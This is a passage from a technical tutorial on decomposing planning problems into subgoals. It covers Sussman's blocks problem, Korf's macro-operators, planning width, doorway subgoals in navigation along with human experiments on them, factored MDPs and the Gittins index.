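Suppose an agent has three possible actions at each step and two subgoals, each five steps away. If it searches for the whole plan at once, it must consider up to $3^{10}=59{,}049$ sequences. If the subgoals are serialisable, it can search for them separately and consider at most $2\times3^5=486$ sequences. If protecting the first subgoal lengthens the route to the second from five steps to seven, the maximum rises to $243+2{,}187=2{,}430$ sequences. This is still a small fraction of the original number, though the plan is two steps longer.

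For an exact factoring, the combined plan must also be as short as possible. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) calls subgoals *optimally serialisable* if following any best plan for the earlier ones with any best plan that achieves the next without undoing them gives a best plan for all of them. Subgoals can fail this test because work on one can also help with another. Nau argues in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans* (1993) that planning research paid too little attention to such cases. If a baker can buy cocoa and candles in two 20-minute round trips or one 22-minute trip, planning the errands separately wastes 18 minutes.

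Knowing the right order doesn't guarantee that the subgoals are easy, either. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* shows that $n$ serialisable subgoals can need a solution whose length grows exponentially with $n$. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Placing the largest disc first, then the next largest and so on is a good order, but with ten discs the shortest solution still takes 1,023 moves, including 512 for the first subgoal.

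### Three blocks and an awkward goal

Gerald Sussman described a small problem in which the obvious subgoals interfere with each other. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

If the agent tries to get A on B first, it moves C to the table and A onto B, but then it has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. If it tries to get B on C first, it can do so in one move, but this leaves A under both other blocks, so it has to take the stack apart. Either way, the agent needs five moves instead of three.

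The second order fails only because the agent took the shortest route to its first subgoal. If it had moved C to the table before putting B on C, it could have finished without undoing anything. So whether subgoals conflict depends partly on how firmly the planner commits to its solution of the first one. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* calls two subgoals *trivially serialisable* for a planner if every partial plan it might form for one of them can be extended into a plan for both. If a planner fixes "move B onto C" as its first action, it can't extend that plan to reach the goal without undoing the move, but if it records only that B must go onto C at some point, it can still insert an earlier move for C. Such loosely specified plans may be harder to handle, so the tutorial recommends the most committed kind of plan under which most problems remain trivially serialisable.

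Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, attributes the interference to the choice of subgoals rather than to the blocks themselves. In his view, the subgoals interfere because the list omits a condition on the bottom of the stack. Adding "C on the table" and then working upwards produces the three-move plan with no conflict.

### Rubik's Cube and macro-operators

No such simple addition works for Rubik's Cube. The natural subgoals are to put each small piece in its place, but the player generally has to move pieces that are already in place to position the others. Every published solution Korf knew of did this. The player also can't simply watch for progress. Korf calculated how far each of the 3,674,160 states of the smaller 2 by 2 by 2 cube is from the solution, and the average was 8.76 twists. He compared these distances with four plausible scores, such as the number of pieces correctly placed.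 None of the scores identified states that were even one twist closer than average, and the states with nearly perfect scores were farther away.

Korf solved this by changing the actions instead of the subgoals. A *macro-operator* is a fixed sequence of moves that the agent treats as one action. Each of his macros may disturb pieces already in place, but by the end it has restored them and placed one more. The subgoals are therefore serialisable again when each macro counts as one action.

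The sliding Eight Puzzle shows how much this saves. Eight numbered tiles and one blank fill a 3 by 3 frame. The blank may start in any of nine positions. Once it is in place, tile 1 may be in any of the remaining eight, tile 2 in any of seven, and so on down to tile 6, which has three. If the puzzle is solvable, the last two tiles are then correct automatically. The number of solvable positions is

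$$9\times8\times7\times6\times5\times4\times3=181{,}440.$$

The agent needs one macro for each wrong position at each stage, which makes only

$$8+7+6+5+4+3+2=35.$$

Each extra piece in a puzzle multiplies the number of states but only adds to the number of macros. The full Rubik's Cube has about $4\times10^{19}$ states, yet once Korf's program has 238 macros, it can solve the cube without any search. It finds the macros by searching outwards from the solved position, which takes roughly as long as solving one scrambled puzzle without them.

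The solutions average about 86 twists on the full cube, whereas 20 are always enough. Korf also proved that, in the worst case, the solution is no longer than the optimal length multiplied by the number of subgoals. His macros therefore factor the problem approximately, with a known limit on the extra length.

The method works because a twist moves each piece to a place that depends only on where that piece was. A macro that places the fifth piece therefore works wherever the sixth and later pieces are. In the Eight Puzzle, a tile's movement also depends on where the blank is, so the agent has to position the blank first. More generally, the method requires that a move's effect on each variable depend only on that variable and those earlier in the order.

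Whether this condition holds depends on how one describes the puzzle. Korf's description lists the position of each piece. Listing which piece occupies each position would convey the same information, but his method generally fails with that list, because what a twist puts into one position depends on what was in another. A solver that used the wrong variables could therefore miss a good division.

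### Finding subproblems by dropping constraints

Korf chose his subgoals by hand. An agent with many different goals needs a way to find new subgoals, and *problem relaxation* is the best-understood method. The agent ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and then restores the constraints one by one, repairing the solution wherever it violates them.

In Sussman's blocks problem, for example, moving A onto B and B onto C is enough if the agent ignores the rule that it can't move a covered block. When the agent restores the rule, it finds that C covers A, which creates a new subproblem of clearing A. It also finds that moving A first would cover B, so B has to move before A. These two repairs produce the three-move plan.

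Wentworth thinks that people plan this way. Someone who needs groceries and is short of time starts by looking for a free hour, ignoring everything else, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, and leaves the route and the space in the car for later. He uses the term *general-purpose search* for a process that accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan. Such a process can call itself on a subgoal. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route to Sacramento just as it would if Sacramento were the destination.

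Search also needs *heuristics*, rules for where to look first. These tend to be specialised, but Wentworth argues that they can still serve a general search because they depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Problems in the same environment share the same constraints, and the same few are usually the hardest to satisfy. For example, a person with little free time benefits from settling the time first, whether they are planning a holiday, a meeting or a trip to the cinema.

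A small test is a maze on a 10 by 10 grid, with a wall down the middle and a single gap in the top row. An agent moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. If it ignores the wall, it can estimate the length of any trip by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. This estimate is exact within either half. For trips between the halves, it averages 8.3 steps, while the true average is 14. The error is largest between the two bottom-row squares on either side of the wall, where the estimate is 1 step and the actual trip takes 19.

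The agent can correct the estimate by remembering that every trip between the halves goes through the gap, which makes the gap a useful subgoal. Of the 9,900 possible trips, 5,000 are between the halves, and this rule makes the estimate exact for all of them. If someone blocks the gap and opens another in the bottom row, the rule misleads the agent on all 5,000. The heuristic survives a change of destination but not this change to the maze, as we would expect from Wentworth's argument.

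But this comparison varied only the destination. An agent whose errands all lie in the left half doesn't need the gap, and one that wants to visit every square gains little from knowing how far it is from any particular square. So the argument is more convincing for a family of similar goals than for goals in general, and how widely a heuristic applies depends on which goals the agent is likely to have.

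### Kitchens that make cooking divisible

In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Philip Agre and Ian Horswill (1997) ask why everyday activities involve so little interference between tasks, rather than how planners cope with it. A *lifeworld*, in their terms, is an environment described by the customary ways of using it. A cat and a cook may share a room but have different lifeworlds, because cupboards and window sills matter to them in different ways. The cook's lifeworld contains many arrangements that keep tasks from disturbing one another. Different jobs take place on different parts of the counter, and tools go back to the same places after use. A screwdriver is free for other work once a screw has been turned, so nobody has to schedule its use. Some objects, such as mixing bowls, do stay committed to one job, and the usual solution is to own several.

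Agre and Horswill tested these ideas with Toast, a program that plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. It relies on a distinction between two types of object, materials and tools. Materials become food, and each passes through a fixed chain of states. An egg goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked, with just one useful action at each stage. Tools, such as forks and whisks, get dirty, but the cook can always clean them.

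The program repeats a short routine. It picks a material that it has started to cook and looks up the action that takes it to the next state. If the action needs tools, the program chooses some of the right kind and first cleans any that are dirty. Toast makes no plan and keeps no record of what it has done, because the current state of a material, such as a beaten egg, is enough to determine what to do with it next. In one run, it had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, lay the table and clean up. It put butter in a pan for the omelette, started the toast while the butter melted, and laid out cutlery while the bread was toasting. *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models* describes the work as a demonstration that an agent can plan such tasks greedily, without backtracking.

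Agre and Horswill also prove why this works. Suppose one policy makes an omelette and stops, another makes toast and stops, and the two act on separate objects. Then any way of alternating between them finishes both dishes, as long as neither policy waits forever for its turn. The agent must also be able to leave one object alone while it works on the other. For example, when a single lever flips two switches together, the agent can easily set either switch if the other doesn't matter, but if both start down, it can never get one up and the other down. With a separate lever for each switch, it can reach all four combinations.

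Their model assumes that the cook can always leave an object exactly as it is, which they acknowledge is not a trivial assumption. An egg in a hot pan, for example, keeps cooking and burns if the cook comes back too late. The cook then has to return to each dish in time, rather than just eventually, so the timing of one dish constrains the work on another. Cooks deal with this partly by setting up warnings, such as a kettle that whistles.

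Some of the structure that Toast depends on is physical. Nobody can unbreak an egg, which limits what a cook has to consider. People created much of the rest. Agre and Horswill compare the kitchen with a hospital, where staff wash their hands, sterilise instruments and treat wrapped tongue depressors as clean instead of constantly checking patients for infection. They follow these routines even when no patient needs them to. This simplifies individual decisions, but somebody still has to do the work at other times, so a measure of the total effort a division requires should include chores such as washing up.

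This makes everyday tasks harder to use as evidence about natural factorings. If many cooks independently divide their work by dish, this may be partly because they all learned in kitchens with enough pans, clean forks and labelled jars. In a kitchen with one pan and no sink, making the omelette and making the pancakes would interfere with each other at every stage. A division can be natural for anyone who enters a particular environment and still result from how earlier agents arranged it to suit solvers with limited memory and two hands.

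### Measuring what remains after the cut

Serialisability doesn't measure how much work each subgoal takes. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) introduced a measure called *width*, along with a search that explores outwards from the starting state and discards almost all the states it reaches. At level 1, the search keeps a new state only if some fact is true there for the first time in the search, and at level 2, only if some pair of facts is true together for the first time. The search is guaranteed to solve a problem of width $k$ at level $k$, because a chain of conditions with at most $k$ facts each leads to the goal by a shortest route.

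In Sussman's problem, getting A onto B and getting B onto C each have width 1, but getting both has width 2. The search at level 1 fails because the solution passes through a state in which B is on C and C is on the table. Each of these facts has already appeared in an earlier state, so the search discards this state as containing nothing new. At level 2 the combination counts as new, so the search keeps the state and completes the tower with its next move.

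Low width greatly reduces the search in bigger problems. Ten blocks have nearly 59 million arrangements. Describing them takes 110 facts: 90 about which block is on which, 10 about which blocks are on the table, and 10 about which have nothing on top. The search therefore keeps at most 110 states at level 1 and at most 5,995, the number of pairs of facts, at level 2. Lipovetzky and Geffner show that many standard planning domains have a small width, whatever the size of the problem, when the goal is a single fact. They then use the same search to split goals with several conditions into subgoals.

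Blai Bonet and Geffner developed a language for writing such divisions. A *policy sketch* is a set of rules over a few features of the state. Each rule describes a change in those features that counts as progress. Any state in which that change has occurred is a subgoal, and a search finds a path to it. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, require that the subgoals cannot form a cycle.

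Suppose a truck on a grid has to bring packages to a depot one at a time. The relevant features are whether the truck is holding a package and how many packages remain undelivered. If a sketch's only rule is to reduce the number undelivered, each subproblem is to deliver one package. This subproblem has width 2 because, after picking up the package, the truck has to drive back across squares it has already visited in the search, and these count as new only in combination with the fact that it now holds the package. A sketch with two rules, first to hold a package and then to deliver it, reduces the width to 1, because the search then has to track only the truck's position to reach a package or the depot.

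The second rule must require the number of undelivered packages to fall. If it required only that the truck stop holding the package, the truck could pick up and put down the same package forever and still satisfy the rules.

If we continue until every subgoal is a single action away, the sketch is a complete policy. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) gives a rule from such a sketch for this domain: if the truck holds nothing and isn't yet at a package, move closer to the nearest undelivered one. Following this rule requires almost no search, but the route may be longer. For example, suppose the truck starts at position 0 on a straight road, with the depot at 10 and packages at 1 and $-2$. Delivering the nearer package first takes $1+9+12+12=34$ steps, while delivering the farther one first takes $2+12+9+9=32$. Width doesn't capture the value lost by dividing the problem this way, because it measures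 only the effort of solving the subproblems.

Current work tries to learn these rules instead of writing them by hand. *Revisiting Landmarks* learns a graph of intermediate conditions from earlier plans and compares it with the delivery sketch, where each rule can apply many times and so creates small loops of similar states. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) and *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) are part of the same effort. The 2026 paper seeks compact policies that choose each action from the current state and goals and work for every problem in a family.

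The delivery sketch is already this general. The same two rules work on a grid of any size with any number of packages, and the width stays at 1. But if a locked gate blocks part of the grid, the truck may have to fetch a key and drive back over the same squares before it can reach a package. The search then has to track the truck's position and the key together, so the width rises to at least 2 unless someone adds a rule for fetching the key.

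## Finding a way through rooms: subgoals at bottlenecks

In the maze with a single gap, the gap was a useful subgoal for every trip between the two halves. A person can spot it on the map, but an agent that discovers its own subgoals needs a rule for finding such places. Researchers have proposed several rules, and most of them favour a doorway or a square beside it. Whether the doorway is worth aiming for also depends on how the agent searches.

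### Two rooms and a door

Suppose two rooms each have four squares, arranged two by two, and an agent can step from any square in a room to any other in that room, including diagonally. A door square joins the rooms and is next to one square in each, called the threshold. The other three squares in each room are back squares. The map has nine squares and 14 connections. The shortest trip from a back square on the left to one on the right takes four steps, passing through the left threshold, the door and the right threshold.

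Every trip between the rooms goes through the door, so dividing the trip there is exact. If the wall had a second door, this would not hold for every trip.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended the notion of an action to include *options*, which are routines that last for several steps. An option has three parts: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy that the agent follows while it lasts, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, the agent can start the option "go to the door" anywhere in the left room. It then moves to the threshold and on to the door, where the option ends with probability 1. Unlike Korf's macro-operators, which are fixed sequences of moves, an option gives a move for every state its policy covers, so an agent that slips onto the wrong square can carry on from there.

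A planner can treat an option as one long action. It needs the expected reward along the way and the option's likely end state and duration, but not the individual moves. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, for instance, a two-step walk to the door multiplies the value of being there by 0.81. Adding options can't lower the best achievable reward as long as the agent can still take single steps. But the definition of an option doesn't specify which options are worth adding.

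### Rules for picking subgoals

In 2009, Şimşek and Barto proposed choosing states with high *betweenness*, meaning that many shortest paths cross them. The nine squares form 36 pairs. The shortest path crosses the door for 16 pairs and each threshold for 15, so the door has the highest betweenness. Choosing the states with the most neighbours would select the thresholds instead, because each has four neighbours and the door has two.

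Other rules divide the map into clusters with many connections inside and few between them. Here the cut that breaks the fewest connections can fall on either side of the door, so the door can belong to either room. A cluster rule finds only a boundary, so someone still has to decide whether the subgoal is the last square before it or the first square after it.

A random walk gives another way to find the clusters. An agent that keeps stepping to a random neighbour tends to stay in one room for a while. The effect of its starting room fades by just under 7% per step, so it takes about ten steps to halve. We can give each square a number for how strongly starting there still favours the left room after many steps:

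| | Left back | Left threshold | Door | Right threshold | Right back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest-fading effect | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | −1 |

Spectral cut methods divide the map where these numbers change sign, so the door is the most central square. Machado and colleagues used similar slow directions in 2017 to define *eigenoptions*, but their routines move the agent towards the extreme values, which on this map are at the back of a room, as far as possible from the door.

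The last rule concerns how much an agent must keep in mind about its goal, which *What do You Want to do Today?* (van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, 2010) calls *relevant goal information*. In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, van Dijk and Polani look for states where the agent has to consider new information about the goal to choose its next move. Suppose an agent in the left room is heading for one of the three back squares on the right, each equally likely. Its next move is the same for all three until it reaches the right threshold, where it needs $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, to choose between them. The rule therefore picks the right threshold, one step past the door, and on the way back it picks the left one.

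This also explains why dividing the problem at the doorway helps an agent with little memory, since until it gets there it only needs to remember "the other room". The same reasoning can favour places that are not bottlenecks. *A space of goals* gives the example of "aiming off", a technique that mountaineers use in poor visibility. A walker who heads straight for a bridge may reach the river without knowing which way to turn. Aiming upstream of the bridge avoids this problem, because the walker then knows to turn downstream at the water. The route is longer, but it takes less information to follow.

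### Routines that make good behaviour easy to find

A badly chosen subgoal can make learning slower than having no subgoal. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, simulated learners in a map of four rooms. A learner with routines for reaching the doorways found the shortest path much sooner than one that could only take single steps. A learner with routines for reaching corners took much longer than either.

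They define the best set of routines as the one that makes an agent choosing at random most likely to behave optimally. On the two-room map, an agent without routines has 3 choices at a left back square, 4 at the threshold, 2 at the door and 4 at the far threshold, so its chance of taking the shortest path to a given back square on the right is 1 in $3\times4\times2\times4=96$. If it can also start the routine "go to the door" anywhere in the left room, it has 4 choices at the first square, 2 at the door and 4 at the far threshold, so its chance rises to 1 in 32.

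The routine can also make a trip harder, because it adds a choice. For a trip between two back squares in the left room, the chance of success falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 4. The agent must also discover the routine, but only once, because many trips can share it. Solway and colleagues multiply such probabilities over all the tasks the agent may face, and choose the routines with the highest product. They prove that these routines also minimise the typical number of random attempts needed to find a solution (its geometric mean) and give the shortest description of all the optimal behaviour. In the example, describing the trip between rooms takes 6.6 bits without the routine and 5 with it.

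Solway and colleagues then tested whether people find such divisions. Forty participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations only by practising which locations were next to each other. The town had two clusters, joined by a link between two locations. Before making deliveries, participants chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After adjustment for chance, they chose the two linking locations 4.4 times as often as the others. Counting neighbours can't explain this, since every location had three. But the linking locations were also central, which makes them good places for a bus stop, so participants could have chosen them without dividing the town into parts.

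Two further experiments didn't involve a bus stop. In one, ten participants had to click all the locations on a shortest path in any order, and they tended to click the bottleneck first. In the other, another 21 participants judged whether a given location was on the shortest path, and they gave correct answers faster when it was at the boundary between clusters. Both results suggest people plan the crossing between clusters first and fill in the other steps later.

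The fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, in which the best division has three regions, one for each position of the largest disc. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Of 35 participants, 17 took the single-boundary route more often and seven took the two-boundary route more often. This is useful evidence because path length can't explain the preference. The navigation experiments are less informative about the criterion because their maps had obvious bottlenecks.

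### One door, three ways of searching

Solway's criterion depends on the map and the tasks but not on the agent's planning algorithm. Correa and colleagues use a score that does depend on the algorithm, and the two-room map is small enough to work out the effect by hand.

The table covers a trip between a back square on the left and one on the right. For the random walk, it gives the average number of moves. For the other two algorithms, it gives the average number of squares examined, counting repeats, when the agent tries neighbours in random order.

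| Algorithm | No subgoal | Door as subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 42 | 42 |
| Breadth-first search | 8 | 11.5 |
| Depth-first search with a growing depth limit | 51 | 20 |

A random walk has to cross the door anyway, so making it a subgoal changes nothing. Breadth-first search does worse with the subgoal because the second search, starting at the door, spreads back into the left room, which a single search from the left would cover only once. The repeated depth-first search re-examines the same squares each time its depth limit grows, so two searches to depth 2 take much less computation than one to depth 4.

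The last two algorithms find a four-step path with or without the subgoal, so the options differ only in how much search they require. For this trip, an agent that uses the repeated depth-first search should divide the problem at the door, and one that uses breadth-first search shouldn't divide it at all. The thresholds are no better for either algorithm, requiring at least 30 examinations with depth-first search and at least 9.5 with breadth-first search.

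Correa and colleagues note that the repeated depth-first search makes up for its long running time by using little memory. It stores only the current path, whereas breadth-first search has to remember every state it has visited. So although every route in this environment crosses the door, whether the door is a useful subgoal can depend on how much memory the agent has.

No subgoal reduces the expected number of moves for a random walk, so Correa and colleagues had to require the algorithm to use one to get any predictions from it. The door is then the best choice on this map, with an average of 34 moves over all trips, compared with 37 for a threshold. This algorithm tends to favour well-connected states on most graphs, but the door has the fewest neighbours of any square. They found that the tendency was weaker on graphs with separate clusters. They also proved that, if every state has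 the same number of neighbours and one keeps only the slowest-fading effect, the random walk's best subgoal is the state where that effect is closest to zero. This justifies the spectral cut rule in terms of the number of moves a search takes, but only for a very inefficient kind of search.

### What 806 people chose

To distinguish between the rules, Correa and colleagues tested people on 30 graphs drawn at random rather than picked for their bottlenecks. The graphs came from the 1,676 eight-state graphs that offered enough trips of at least three steps. Of the 952 people who completed the experiment, 806 navigated efficiently enough to be included, which left 21 to 30 people per graph.

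Each participant saw eight icons arranged randomly in a circle, so that distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the graph. While they moved, the screen showed only the connections from their current location. They completed 30 longer trips, alternating with 30 one-step trips that the researchers chose to even out how often people visited each location. Without the one-step trips, someone who named the most familiar location would have given much the same answers as someone who chose subgoals to reduce planning.

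Participants then answered three kinds of question. For each of ten trips, they chose a place they would visit on the way. For the same trips, they chose a subgoal or said they would use none. Finally, they chose one location they would like to be able to teleport to. The researchers measured how much better each rule predicted the answers than a model in which people choose at random. Higher numbers in the table mean better predictions and can be compared within a column.

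| Rule | Place on the way | Subgoal | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Planning cost, repeated depth-first search | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Solway and colleagues' criterion | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Inferred clusters (Tomov and colleagues, 2020) | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |
| Number of visits | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
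| Number of neighbours | 1,923 | 2,534 | 116 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |
| Spectral cut | 1,236 | 1,504 | 1 |

Planning cost with repeated depth-first search did better than both the compression account of Solway and colleagues and the cluster account of Tomov and colleagues. On the first two questions, people were on average slightly less likely to choose the states that the spectral cut rule favoured.

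The best predictor, however, was betweenness, which depends only on the graph. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use it as an easier substitute for working out how much search planning requires. The data fit that explanation, but they equally fit the simpler view that people look for places many routes share, without considering the amount of search. The planning-cost account also had three chances to fit, one for each algorithm, and the experiment didn't establish which algorithm people use. The experiment therefore gives only indirect support to the claim that a person's subgoals depend on how they search.

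Most of this evidence comes from what people said about their subgoals, but their routes partly matched what they said. When a participant took one of several equally short paths, it passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. People who named subgoals more often took somewhat shorter paths. The instructions told everyone that subgoals might help, so we can't tell from this experiment how often people would use them unprompted.

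In *First-Person Perceptual Guidance Behavior Decomposition using Active Constraint Classification*, Feit and Mettler (2017) looked for subgoals in people's movements instead of asking about them. People steered a simulated vehicle from 20 starting positions, past obstacles, into one narrow corridor. Feit and Mettler assumed that a driver reaches a subgoal where a turn ends and straight travel begins. These points clustered where paths from different starts came together, much as betweenness would suggest.

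### Why the best options are hard to find

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, studied which options make planning fastest. Their planner uses value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states it can reach. If only one back square on the right has a reward and all values start at zero, correct values spread one step further from that square with each pass over the map. They reach the left back squares after four passes.

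Jinnai and colleagues consider options that start in a single state and, in their algorithms, run to the goal. On the two-room map, one such option starting at the door reduces the planner's four passes to three. Starting it at the left threshold instead reduces them to two, because the back squares are then one step from the start of the option.

On larger maps, choosing the fewest options that keep planning within a given number of passes is NP-hard, even if actions have no random effects. The proof shows that this problem includes another one known to be hard, choosing the fewest teams that together include every employee. On the map used in the proof, each employee has a square one step from the square of every team they belong to, and each team's square is two steps from the goal. An employee's square needs three passes, but an option from a team's square to the goal reduces this to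 two for all the team's members. Finding the fewest options that solve the map in two passes therefore means finding the fewest teams that include everyone.

An agent could settle for a set of options that is somewhat larger than necessary. If actions have no random effects, Jinnai and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose set is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. No efficient algorithm can improve on that rate of growth unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. If actions have random effects, then under a similar assumption, no efficient algorithm can have a much better guarantee than keeping every candidate option. Adding the best option one at a time doesn't always find the best set either. In one of their six-state examples, the best single option isn't in the best pair.

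These results are for the worst case, and maps with rooms seem easier. In a four-room grid, the best options started close to the bottlenecks. Options chosen by betweenness were nearly as good, especially when the planner could add only a few. But even the efficient algorithms have to solve the task before choosing options for it, so they can't save work on a single task.

An agent that has to discover its own subgoals therefore needs either a rule that takes little computation or enough similar tasks to make the effort worthwhile. Betweenness can be such a rule if the agent already has a sample of good routes, because it can count how often each place appears on them. Two agents that sample different routes or use different rules should still agree on the door between two rooms. On a map without clear bottlenecks, they are much less likely to agree, and we can't expect both to find the best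 subgoals.

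## Looking after many machines: dividing the world into separate parts

Besides dividing a trip into stages at a doorway, an agent can divide the world into parts, each with its own small problem. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) describes a system administrator who looks after $m$ computers connected in a ring. Each computer either works or has failed. At each step, the administrator earns a fixed amount for every working computer and can reboot one computer. When a computer fails, the next one in the ring becomes much more likely to fail too.

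### A few numbers for a trillion states

A ring of 40 computers has $2^{40}$ states, or about 1.1 trillion, so nobody could write out its transition probabilities state by state. But a computer's chance of working at the next step depends only on its own condition, its neighbour's condition and whether the administrator reboots it. A *factored MDP* takes advantage of this. It describes each state by a set of variables and gives each variable a small table of its own. In one version of the ring, a rebooted computer always works at the next step, and the others follow this table:

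| Computer now | Neighbour working | Neighbour failed |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Failed | 0.0475 | 0.0238 |

The probability of any change in the whole network is the product of the entries for the individual computers. The same table applies to every computer, so it describes a ring of any size.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) looks for structure in rewards, values, observations and the relationships among features, as well as in transitions. Its example is an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe the robot's situation, with 400 possible combinations. Handing over the coffee has no effect on the mail, and the robot can tell whether there is mail only when it is in the mailroom. Guestrin and colleagues add structure that depends on context. For example, one cell of a factory may receive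 parts from any other cell, but while it is working on an order for a cylindrical part, only the cells with a lathe matter.

### Why the values don't split

The administrator's reward is a sum with one term per computer. We would like the value of a state, the total reward expected from it, to be such a sum too. We can test this on a ring of four computers in which 1 affects 2, 2 affects 3, 3 affects 4, and 4 affects 1. We assume nobody reboots anything and look at the chance that computer 3 is working later.

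After one step, this chance depends on computers 2 and 3. A failure of computer 2 lowers it by 0.475 if computer 3 is working now, but by only 0.024 if computer 3 has already failed. A sum of one number for computer 2 and one for computer 3 can't reproduce this. The best such sum is wrong by 0.11 in every entry of the table.

The chance that computer 3 is working after two steps also depends on computer 1. If computers 1, 2 and 3 are all working now, the chance is 0.882. If 1 has failed but 2 and 3 are working, it is 0.667. If 3 has failed and 2 is working, the failure of 1 lowers the chance only from 0.088 to 0.067. After three steps, the chance depends on the whole ring. It is also harder to calculate, because the conditions of 2 and 3 after two steps both depend on whether 2 was working after one, so their probabilities can no longer simply be multiplied together.

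A state's value adds up these chances over all future steps, so it depends on every computer and can't be split into a sum of separate terms, one for each computer. Koller and Parr (1999) make the general point in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* that the value function does not keep the structure of the process. Here the links between computers are strong, since a failed neighbour halves a computer's chance of working. Very weak links, as in Simon's nearly decomposable building, would do less harm.

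The administrator's decisions would remain connected even without cables between the computers. Each computer would run and fail independently, but the administrator could still reboot only one at a time, so the best choice would depend on which of them had failed. The office robot has the same difficulty because it can't be in the coffee room and the mailroom at once. A problem may therefore not divide into separate parts even when each part directly influences few others, because influence spreads over time and a shared resource connects parts that never affect one another directly.

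### Planning as if values add

Koller and Parr argue that in many such problems the value function is nearly additive, and that a planner can treat it as a sum. For the ring, the approximation might be

$$V(x)\approx w_0+\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is 1 if computer $i$ is working and 0 otherwise. Forty computers then need 41 weights instead of a trillion values. More elaborate terms could cover pairs of neighbours. These would capture the first step exactly, but the second step already involves three computers.

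The planner still has to check its weights against every state. The error in each state is a sum of terms about neighbouring pairs of computers, which lets Guestrin and colleagues find the worst state without listing them all. The planner can remove one computer at a time from the calculation. For each combination of conditions of that computer's two remaining neighbours, it records which condition of the computer makes the error largest. In a ring of 40, this takes about 300 small evaluations for each possible action. In their experiments, the method handled problems with more than $10^{40}$ states.

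They also bound the loss. Let $\beta$ be the largest error, in any state, between the approximate value of the final policy and what one step of reward plus the approximate value of the next state would give. If the planner settles on a policy, that policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best one. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=1$ and 40 computers that each earn 1 per step, the loss is at most 18 points, while the total reward can't exceed 400. The planner can calculate this figure only after it has finished, and someone has to choose the terms $h_i$ beforehand. A poor choice makes $\beta$ large and the guarantee useless.

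No algorithm can solve every factored MDP both exactly and efficiently. Guestrin and colleagues note that the work of exact algorithms can grow exponentially with the size of the compact description. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that planning with compact models of this kind is complete for exponential time, so the limit doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

### Projects that wait their turn

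One family of problems with a shared resource does divide exactly. An agent has several independent projects and works on one at each step. That project pays a reward and may change its state, while all the others stay frozen. Ten projects with 100 states each have $10^{20}$ joint states. In the 1970s, John Gittins proved that the agent needs only one number for each state of each project, or 1,000 numbers in all. The *Gittins index* of a project in state $x$ is

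$$G(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\mid x\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\mid x\big]},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\tau$ is any rule for when to stop. The index is the highest average reward per discounted step that the agent can get by working on the project for a while. The optimal policy is always to work on the project with the highest index.

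Suppose project A gives rewards of 2, then 8, then 1 forever, while project B always gives 4, and $\gamma=0.9$. Stopping A after one step gives an average of 2, after two steps $(2+7.2)/1.9=4.84$, and after three steps 3.69. The index of A is the largest of these averages, 4.84, and the index of B is 4. The agent should work on A for two steps and then switch to B for good, which earns 41.6 in total. An agent that compared only the immediate rewards would stay with B and earn 40.

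The index also accounts for what the agent can learn. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives the example of two drugs whose success rates are unknown, with every rate equally likely at first. The first drug has had two successes and three failures, and the second six successes and seven failures. Their estimated success rates are 0.43 and 0.47, but with $\gamma=0.9$ their indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156. The next patient should therefore get the first drug despite its lower estimate, because there is more left to learn about it. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* points out that a single table of indices is enough for a trial with any number of drugs.

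Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the index as the value of a certain reward that would make the agent indifferent between taking it and continuing with the project. In their example, an agent already has a prize worth 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes. The first contains 14 with probability one half, the second contains 18 with probability one fifth, and otherwise they are empty. The agent can keep only one prize in the end. Opening the first box is just worth its cost when the prize in hand is $G_1$, and similarly for the second, where

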